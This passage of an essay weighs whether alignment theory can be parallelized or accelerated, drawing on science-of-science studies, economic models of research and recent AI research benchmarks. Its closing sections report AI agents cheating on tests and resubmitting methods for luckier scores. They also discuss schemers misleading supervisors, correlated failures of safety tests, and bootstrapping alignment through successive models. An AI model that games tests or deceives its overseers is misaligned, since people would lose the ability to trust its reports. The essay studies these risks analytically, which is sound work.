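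Alignment theory, with the commenter's ten to twenty original thinkers, is far smaller than the fields in which Chu and Evans saw these problems. A crash program that added thousands of researchers could bring it to that size. If they all learned the subject from the same few papers, a mistaken concept might become harder to replace.

### Do small teams have the new ideas?

Soares's picture of the lone theorist would gain support if small teams produced more original work than large ones. In the best-known research on this question, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, reported that they do. They used a disruption index, which depends on what later papers cite. Let F be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references.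 The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

D ranges from −1 to 1. If five of ten later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and three cite only the references, D is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. A high score suggests that the paper replaced the work it built on, and a low score suggests that it developed that work.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption scores fell by 70% for scientific papers and by less for patents and software. Papers by one author were as likely as papers by five to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for subject matter, nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained. They also found that small teams drew on older and less popular ideas and waited much longer for recognition. Their later, expanded version, *Large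 teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million works.

The result has not held up well, because a long reference list lowers a paper's score on the index even if the research is just as original. Larger teams cite more references, and the more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to cite at least one of them too. After adjusting for changes in citation habits, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that scores rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they considered no more than noise.

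Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the disagreement by running every reasonable version of the analysis on the same data. Of 320 statistical models, 222 showed a significant disadvantage for larger teams and 38 showed a significant advantage. Of the 60 models they considered most defensible, all of which compared papers by the same author, 58 favoured small teams. But the effect was tiny. On average, a team of seven scored about 5% of a standard deviation lower on disruption than a team of two, while the gap between a typical author and one in the top tenth for disruption was about 30% of a standard deviation.

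The argument changed direction again in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie 2026), which analysed 47 million papers. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of single authors, the advantage of small teams reversed. They also designed a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index is also much better than the old one at identifying prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs, though part of that success may come from popularity, because a heavily cited paper will usually score well against any single reference. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes research more disruptive, since larger teams may differ in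 their topics and resources.

So the sign of the effect depends on the method, and most of the careful estimates are small. They are too weak a basis for deciding how to organise alignment theory. Even a reliable disruption index would not measure serial depth, because the papers people cite together don't show which ideas they needed first.

One recommendation from this research still holds, because it applies to single researchers and large teams alike. James Evans told UChicago News, for *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, that funders should back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" and expect most of them to fail. To use invented figures, if each approach to a theory has a 5% chance of success, ten independent approaches have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success. If all ten rest on the same wrong assumption, they all fail. These figures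 illustrate the commenter's argument for variety.

### How long do mathematical problems wait?

Mathematics is closer than the life sciences to the kind of work MIRI did, and mathematicians often record when a problem was posed and when it was solved. In 2014, AI Impacts, a research project co-founded by Katja Grace, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and it updated the list in 2020. The time they stayed open fitted a curve with a half-life of roughly 100 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 16% chance of being settled in the next 25 years, however long it has already been open.

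This probably exaggerates how long mathematical problems usually take, because a conjecture proved in a month rarely gets its own name or an encyclopedia mention. The shape of the curve is more interesting than the half-life. If every conjecture needed a similarly long chain of steps, few would be solved in the early decades and many later. A steady rate suggests instead that each solution depends on an unpredictable idea. But a mixture of easy and hard problems could hide the chains, so the curve doesn't rule them out.

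Pierre de Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. For most of those 357 years, mathematicians lacked earlier results that Wiles's proof needed. His route did not exist until the 1950s, when Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura began to develop a conjecture linking two distant areas of mathematics. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that this conjecture would imply Fermat's claim, and Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that it did. Wiles then worked on a proof almost entirely alone for seven years. He announced it in 1993, found a serious gap, and repaired it a year later with Richard Taylor. Once the earlier results existed, Wiles needed about eight years, which is close to what Soares means by a handful of years in a mountain lair.

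The Polymath projects tested the opposite way of working. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem together in public, with each person posting small ideas as they came. He proposed that they look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large grids. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. So theoretical work can sometimes be shared far more widely than mathematicians had assumed. However, the group already knew the theorem was true, because Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved it by other methods in 1991.

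In a later Polymath project on prime numbers, the group was very good at improving arguments, but the new methods came from individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. The group cut that figure to 4,680 within a few months. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that brought it down to 600, and the group used his ideas to reach 246.

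Another project, begun in 2010, came closest to testing serial depth. Its participants took on a problem Paul Erdős posed in the 1930s: whether a sequence of plus and minus ones can stay balanced along every evenly spaced selection that starts from the beginning. The many capable mathematicians involved reduced it to a simpler question, but for five years they could not get past a missing result. Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł supplied that result early in 2015 with a theorem about a related class of sequences, which they had not developed for this purpose. Terence Tao, who had taken part in the project, combined their methods with the group's reduction and solved the problem that September.

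## Can more researchers shorten the work?

The mathematicians working on Erdős's problem had plenty of colleagues but still waited five years for a missing result. If alignment research ever gets a crash program, much of the money will pay for more people, but the theory will arrive sooner only if those people speed up the slow parts. Software managers and economists have studied how much an extra worker adds to a project and reached different conclusions.

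### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of an operating system for IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded from the experience that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers have to learn the system, and teaching them takes time from the people who had been making progress. Managers have to divide up the work again. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190.

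Brooks called his rule an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies mainly to projects close to their deadline. Suppose a new alignment researcher needs three years of training and takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time throughout. The training uses 0.6 person-years of the colleague's time, which the newcomer makes up for with about seven months of full work. The field should hire this person if it has twenty years left, but not if it has only three. So Brooks's law is a reason to recruit early, but it gives no reason to think the work takes decades.

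Toby Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project mentions Brooks's book as a source on diminishing returns from parallel labour. Ord remarks that business examples of serial depth span a couple of years at most. This fits software projects well, but it is weaker evidence about theory. Companies rarely start projects that cannot pay off for 25 years, so business books would contain few long chains of serial work even if science had many.

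Brooks also described how extra people can speed up work that only one person can do. A chief programmer writes the important code, and a team of assistants does everything else. One answer in the thread *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* applies this idea to alignment. Helpers could cook for the theorist and mow the lawn, and experts could answer questions that would otherwise take days of reading. Katja Grace relies on the same effect across a whole economy when she replies to Yudkowsky that growth lets one person do more in sequence.

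If a theorist has 15 free hours a week for hard thinking and helpers free up five more, a 25-year chunk of work takes just under 19 years. This assumes that the theorist is limited by the hours available for thinking. Few people can concentrate for twice as long just because someone else takes over their other tasks, so the gain probably runs out quickly. Soares's model leaves out even this limited gain, since it assumes nobody can finish a 25-year chunk any faster.

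### Progress as a power of the number of researchers

Growth economists usually ignore how a team organises itself and ask only how its output changes with its size. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the number of new ideas per year is

δ × N^λ × A^φ.

N is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, they produce fewer than twice as many because some duplicate each other's work.

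With λ = 0.5, doubling the staff makes the work go 1.41 times as fast (the square root of 2). The value of λ matters much more for large speed-ups. In the invented example of a 40-year chain of research with advanced AI ten years away, the theory would arrive in time if research went five times as fast.

| λ | Speed-up from doubling the staff | Staff needed to go five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
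| 0.1 | 1.07 times | About 10 million times as many |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 625 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 25 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | About 9 times as many |

Published estimates cover much of this range. In a 1993 paper on American patents, the economist Samuel Kortum reported that studies of how strongly patenting responds to research spending had found values between about 0.1 and 0.6. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, and the companies studied were mostly developing products, so the numbers may not apply to mathematics or philosophy.

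Crowding is also hard to tell apart from growing difficulty, because either can explain why the same progress takes more researchers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors calculated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, the problems must have become 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, they became only about four times harder, and crowding accounts for the rest.

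### A ceiling on useful effort

Under Jones's formula, a field with enough people can move at any speed, whatever the value of λ. With λ = 0.5, going fifty times as fast takes 2,500 times the staff, which is expensive but possible in principle. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that such unlimited speed is implausible. He imagines a robot factory where engineers are trying to make the robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

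He therefore adds another quantity, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets people divide the work, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. For the factory, an accurate computer simulation of the production line would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. In a simplified form, if P is the largest number of researchers that the field can use at present, the speed of research is proportional to

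min(N, P)^λ.

Suppose a field has 15 researchers, can use at most 60, and has a λ of 0.5. Hiring 45 more people doubles its speed. If it grows to 375, Jones's formula predicts that it will work five times as fast as it did with 15 and finish a 40-year chain in eight years. With the ceiling of 60, it still works only twice as fast and needs 20 years. The other 315 people contribute nothing until someone raises P.

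Trammell was writing about a future in which AI systems do AI research, so that better AI means more researchers, who then build better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from empirical evidence that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. Trammell thinks the usual evidence leaves out how quickly the ceiling rises. Assuming that the feedback would be strong enough without a ceiling, he distinguishes three cases:

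- The ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort. Progress then accelerates just as the older models predict.
- The ceiling rises more slowly than research effort, but faster than the technology that the research is improving. Progress still takes off, but more slowly.
- The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but it doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

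Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is true. He writes that the relevant parameter "has barely been studied", and that limits on parallel work will not necessarily delay anything. To measure the parameter, he suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. Fixing the time and the problem would help separate crowding from growing difficulty, which is not possible with the chip data.

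His full paper suggests another test that bears more directly on serial depth. Researchers could take a series of past improvements to an AI training method and check whether each would have worked without the others. Improvements that work separately could have been developed at the same time, while those that only work together probably had to come in order. Researchers could try a similar test on the theorems of agent foundations, but they would learn little about the theorems still missing.

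### Which account does MIRI's claim need?

Brooks's law is not enough to support MIRI's argument, because the delay from training newcomers fades after a few years. Jones's formula with a λ of about 0.5 counts against the argument, because it implies that enough hiring could speed up the theory by any amount. A fivefold speedup would take about 25 times as many researchers, but the field is so small that it would still be small at that size.

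A very low λ would support MIRI's argument almost as well as a ceiling would. If λ is 0.1, a field that starts with 15 people needs about 146 million to go five times as fast. But only a ceiling, like the one at forty people in Soares's model, would support the claim that extra people make no difference at all, however many there are.

MIRI's argument also requires the ceiling to stay low, and Trammell's model doesn't show that it will. He describes a limit set by today's tools, and says that better tools might later let people do the same job much faster. Soares's 25-year chunks stay the same length whatever anyone invents. To defend that assumption, MIRI would have to explain why nobody will find better ways to divide up theoretical work over decades.

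A fairly good explanation is that alignment theory lacks the concepts that would help researchers divide the work. In a theoretical field, clear concepts and well-posed questions are the most useful tool for sharing work, since each person can then take a question. If researchers need the missing theory to divide the work, the field can't raise its ceiling until it has done much of the serial part. Trammell makes the related point that raising the ceiling is a research problem subject to the same constraints as any other.

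This explanation doesn't cover every cause of a low ceiling. Trammell distinguishes the serial depth of experiments, where one computation has to wait for another, from the difficulty of coordinating people, who might duplicate each other's plans or miss each other's results. MIRI's complaint that too few experts can recognise a sound proposal is about coordination. Better-trained judges or better managers might fix that problem. One contributor to the thread on theory work thought industry research groups undervalue managers who can keep several researchers on one task and prevent burnout.

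Some of MIRI's advice would limit how much adding researchers could shorten the work. Soares recommends caution about publishing results that might speed up AI. That may be wise, but researchers cannot build on work they haven't seen, and two groups that keep their results secret may spend years on the same idea.

### How close is the field to its ceiling?

A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once matters only once the field has reached it, even if the limit is low. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update guessed that the field had ten to twenty original thinkers. If that was roughly right, the field had fewer people at the time than could usefully work on the project even in Soares's model. On his figures, doubling a staff of twenty would halve the length of the project.

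MIRI did little in 2021 and 2022 to find out whether more people would help. It reported in its update that its agent foundations team stayed the same size in those years and that it made no effort to expand the team. One reader of *A note about differential technological development* asked why MIRI didn't do more to enable people to work on agent foundations if more people should be doing so.

A very small field might even gain more than proportionally from new members. Another commenter in *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, who had experience in academia, estimated a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent researchers would see a new problem the same way and get on well enough to make each other more productive. The commenter was not surprised that about ten new alignment researchers had failed to produce such a match.

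If those odds apply to any given pair, the growing number of pairs that slows large teams down in Brooks's account becomes an advantage. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, which would contain less than a quarter of one good partnership on average, even at the better odds. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should contain between about 5 and 25, so a tenfold increase in researchers brings a 110-fold increase in good partnerships. The odds are only one person's impression, and the partners would still have to find each other. Still, the calculation shows that a λ estimated from large industries may be too pessimistic for a field of twenty people.

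MIRI could reply that the field is small because few people are able to do the work. In that case, the commenter's count measures the supply of talent, and a hiring program would mostly add people who cannot form an original approach. The count alone can't show whether this is true, so it would help to know how many capable people wanted to do such research but couldn't find a job or a mentor.

The answer affects how much recruiting is worth. Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project estimates that an extra hour of building a movement early could produce a hundred extra hours of labour later. If that made the field a hundred times larger and λ were 0.5, research would go ten times as fast, but it would go no faster if the field were already at its ceiling. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too quickly might change its core values or collapse.

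### Christiano's trade of time for people

Paul Christiano, who had disputed Yudkowsky's argument in 2013, discussed a related question on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Robert Wiblin asked him how to feel about all AI research going 20% faster, on safety as well as capabilities. Christiano replied that "it doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective". Others have taken the interview to mean that he rejects the idea that safety research is harder to divide among researchers than AI research in general. His answer fits that reading, but he didn't discuss in that answer how easily either kind of research can be divided.

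The question already assumes that safety research can go 20% faster. Suppose a theory needs 25 years and AGI is 26 years away. If both go 20% faster, the theory takes 20.8 years and AGI takes 21.7, so the theory still arrives first. If only AGI speeds up, the theory is more than three years late. Soares could accept the first calculation, but he objects that extra people and money lead to the second case, because they speed up AGI without speeding up the serial part of alignment.

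Christiano came closer to Soares's subject when he compared the world with one in which twice as many people work on AI and half of them care about the long-term future. He thought this would be a good trade, though he acknowledged that it would leave less time to think about alignment. His view is reasonable if much of the useful work can be done in parallel.

Christiano wanted more people to do three kinds of work. Some would look for approaches to alignment that still work for very powerful systems. Others would run experiments on human reasoning, such as whether people can judge a debate between two AI systems. Engineers would build the ideas into real machine learning systems. He expected these jobs to suit different people, so filling one wouldn't take people from the others. This shows only that alignment research has branches that can proceed in parallel. The conceptual branch, which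 is closest to MIRI's theory, could still take a long time and be hard to divide among researchers, and he said it was difficult to spend money on.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of alignment belongs to the conceptual branch. Wiblin and Harris's interview also records Christiano's view that developers without a full theory might still manage by trying things, testing them hard and seeing what works. Someone who holds that view would see slow progress in the conceptual branch as less of a problem.

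### Trying many approaches at once

Researchers might also pursue many different chains of work at the same time, without splitting up any of them. No team would go any faster, but the wait could end as soon as one of them succeeded.

Suppose there are many possible routes to the theory, and each is equally likely to take 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 years. Nobody can tell in advance which routes are short, and each team follows a different route from start to finish. A single team takes 30 years on average. With several teams, the theory arrives when the team on the shortest route finishes.

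| Number of independent teams | Average wait for the first success | Chance of success within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 20% |
| 2 | 22 years | 36% |
| 5 | 14.2 years | 67% |
| 10 | 11.1 years | 89% |
| 20 | 10.1 years | 99% |

So exploring in parallel can cut the expected wait by almost two thirds, even when every route is completely serial. The gain comes from differences in the routes' lengths, and the wait can't be shorter than the shortest route. If every route took exactly 25 years, twenty teams would wait as long as one. Soares's model describes that situation, because the project needs all four of its long chunks. Whether more theorists would help therefore depends on how much the possible routes differ in length, as well as on their average length.

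The table also assumes that the teams are independent. If all twenty start from the same concepts and those concepts lead to a 50-year route, the field waits 50 years. Trammell makes this point about copies of a single AI model, which have similar biases. He suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. For the same reason, ten more alignment researchers trained by the same mentors might add very little.

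Researchers can't avoid serial work by trying everything at once. In Trammell's example from AI design, a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. There are also far more possible theories than teams, so people have to choose which ones to pursue. They choose better when they know how earlier attempts went, so they still have to wait for some results.

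One contributor to the thread on theory work proposed starting a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that about 1% would succeed. If the teams are independent, a hundred have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand, which would need 4,000 people, are almost certain to have one. Another participant replied that this was a good idea but didn't quite answer the question, since it only has many serial researchers work in parallel in the hope that one succeeds.

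The plan also needs someone to recognise which teams have succeeded. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 teams find a correct theory, and 5% of the others wrongly believe that they have. A developer who couldn't tell the 10 correct theories from the roughly 50 false ones and picked one at random would be right about one time in six. In most of science, further tests would gradually expose the false theories. With a superintelligence, MIRI expects that the first serious test could also be the last, so adding teams makes the field more dependent on expert judges, which MIRI thinks the field lacks.

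## Can AI systems do the slow thinking faster?

Running many copies of an AI system is like hiring more researchers. If researchers can't divide the work on the theory, a thousand copies would help no more than a thousand people, and Trammell adds that copies of one model share its biases. A faster AI system, however, could shorten the sequence without anyone having to divide it. Soares assumes in his model that nobody can finish a 25-year chunk of work in less than 25 years, but that assumption is about human brains, and a machine might get through each step in a tenth of the time. This is the strongest challenge to the premise that neither people nor machines can shorten the sequence enough, because it holds even if MIRI is right about how serial the work is.

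### Twenty-five years of thinking in two

Suppose AI systems good enough to do alignment theory appear two years before superintelligence, and the theory still needs 25 years of work that must be done in sequence. To finish in time, the systems have to think 12.5 times as fast as the people they replace. They also have to think equally well, and no step can wait for a person or an experiment.

A factor of 12.5 is easier to reach than it sounds, because machines can work without rest. If a theorist has 15 hours a week for hard thinking, a machine that works all 168 hours would need to get only about 12% more done per hour. If the theorist could concentrate for 40 hours a week, the machine would need to be three times as fast. Both figures are slightly too low, since people sometimes solve a problem while they are away from it.

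Waiting matters more. Let f be the share of the chain that goes at human speed whatever the machine does, and s the machine's speed on the rest. The number of years the chain takes is then

25 × (f + (1 − f) / s).

Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the chain that waits | Years of waiting | Speed needed on the rest to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.5 times |
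| 2% | 0.5 | About 16 times |
| 4% | 1 | 24 times |
| 6% | 1.5 | 47 times |
| 8% | 2 | No speed is enough |

If each of the 25 years of research includes a month of waiting that the machine can't shorten, the waiting alone takes 25 months, which is longer than the two years available. The wait could be for a training run to finish, or for people to check a result before the machine builds on it. If mistakes force the machine to do every step twice on average, it has to work 25 times as fast as people to finish in two years, and that assumes it detects its mistakes.

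Most of Soares's 25 years came from waiting for new generations of researchers, and it isn't obvious how a fast machine would replace those generations. AI companies release new models every few months, but they train each one on much the same texts as the last. A new model would replace a new generation only if it could identify what was wrong with the concepts in those texts. Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually think in more varied ways than human teams, because artificial networks are easier to alter than brains.

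### Alignment research that a test can score

The most direct evidence on AI systems doing alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The study covered ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper on it before seeing any results. It would then train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and share the score with the other agents.

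The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 60% to 90% would have closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each fault into one score, which was zero if the model failed to improve on any one test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

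The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the ones chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

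The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the comparison is good evidence that AI can speed up a cycle of proposing, training and testing.

It is weaker evidence about theory, because people had already done the conceptual work of deciding what counts as deception and how to test for it. The cycle was also unusually short. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious faults may appear only after an AI has been working for days, which would make each trial much longer, and that alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities. In the arithmetic above, longer trials increase the share of the chain spent waiting.

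The agents also proposed similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from the existing literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel, the winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In the simulated conversations used as a final check, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So the agents can depart from the usual approaches when required to, but doing so doesn't reliably improve the results.

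### Mathematical problems that people have already stated

Agent foundations is more like mathematics than like correcting chatbots' faults. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked for their difficulty and interest. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, with 72 hours and $300 of computing. It had to write its answer in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, taking about 15 hours on one and 16 on the other. Four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, but 172 further attempts on most of the remaining problems failed.

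By October 29, eight weeks later, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This count includes solutions from any source, so it is not a score under the original rules. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which had published 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, and they fall into 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating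 such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

Mathematicians have checked only part of this work. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. An AI system that builds quickly on its own unchecked results can spread such errors just as quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

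The clearest figure for speed comes from the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for nearly 90 years. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. The model began with everything mathematicians had learned in those 90 years, so the 105 hours cover only the last stretch of the work. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem also allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its model completed that last stretch in far less time than the eight years Andrew Wiles needed to finish the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

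A system like this could have prevented some of the delays in the history of theory. The mathematicians working on Erdős's problem about plus and minus ones were stuck for five years because they lacked a theorem. If they had been able to state it, an AI might have proved it in a week.

### Finding the right concepts

To develop logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues first had to come up with a test for a good reasoner, which judges it by how well its prices hold up against traders. They then proved that a computable procedure can pass this test. An AI system might have managed the proof if someone had given it the definitions, but a proof checker could not have shown that the test was a good one to choose.

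Einstein's route to general relativity involved a similar mixture. A system that had read all of mathematics could have immediately found the geometry he needed, which he spent about a year learning. AI already does something like this. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. It is less clear that an AI would have suggested in 1912 that gravity might be geometry.

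If machines do every proof instantly, but a fifth of a 25-year chain of research consists of people finding new concepts at their usual pace, the chain still takes five years. That could be fast enough if AI progress were slow, but it is too long for a two-year window.

The best test of open-ended work so far had discouraging results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two machine learning papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

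The agents did all of the engineering without help, and the authors gave them fairly good marks for originality, 3 out of 4 on one paper and 2 on the other. But they lacked judgement. They proposed directions much like those of the human authors, then rejected them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats to the findings instead of changing the design. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so making the same agent faster would not have prevented the failure.

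Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but AI companies have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

There are also hints that AI systems can find questions as well as answers. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed that the mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, this is an important ability, although finding a good question within an established field is easier than developing a new set of basic concepts.

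Kirgis and colleagues' method would suit agent foundations. Someone could give an AI system the question behind an unpublished paper on, say, decision theory under logical uncertainty, and ask the researchers who wrote it whether the system had made progress. They would be better judges than any benchmark, but they might undervalue an answer that rejected their framework, and Soares thinks the field may need that sort of answer.

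### Could anyone trust the helper?

One reason to share MIRI's distrust of using unaligned AIs to align superintelligence is that the abilities the work requires would also help an AI mislead its supervisors. To invent a theory of how minds hold goals, an AI would have to be very good at reasoning about minds, including those of its supervisors, and at carrying out long projects on its own. Its developers would therefore need to have aligned it already, without the theory they wanted it to supply.

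The usual reply is to proceed in small steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes one such plan, which draws on proposals by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and others. Developers start with an agent that they have confirmed is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. People and this agent together produce the evidence that a slightly more capable successor is safe, and the successor helps with the one after that, so no agent has to align something far more capable than itself.

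Chen and colleagues tried a small version of one such step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version to 65% on a combined alignment score. The released model, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only those ten faults.

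The uneven abilities of present systems also support the reply. In 2026, AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, but have failed at a six-day research project. A system may therefore be useful for the proofs in a theory well before it can seize power. This is less reassuring for the conceptual work, because finding good concepts and managing a long project probably require the same broad judgement that would make an AI dangerous.

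The plan itself takes serial time, since developers can't assess a generation until they have finished training it. If each generation takes three months, only eight fit into two years. Errors also accumulate. If each handover has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is only about 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, like deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, people make systematic errors. They think alignment involves many tasks of this second kind, because nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes,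 such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real system.

Combining such results is another task that people do badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of ten tests has a 20% chance of missing a misaligned system. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption that makes them useless, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Someone who assumed the tests were independent would greatly underestimate the risk, even if each test result were accurate.

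People make these mistakes without AI, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be harder to check, partly because developers train agents on human approval. This training removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't know to look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested.

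MIRI's complaint that few experts can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one therefore becomes more serious when machines write the proposals, because there will be far more of them and they will all look good. The agents' record on honesty is also mixed. On tasks the agents could do, Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. On impossible coding tasks, Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. A request for a complete theory of alignment may be closer to an impossible task than to the ten faults.

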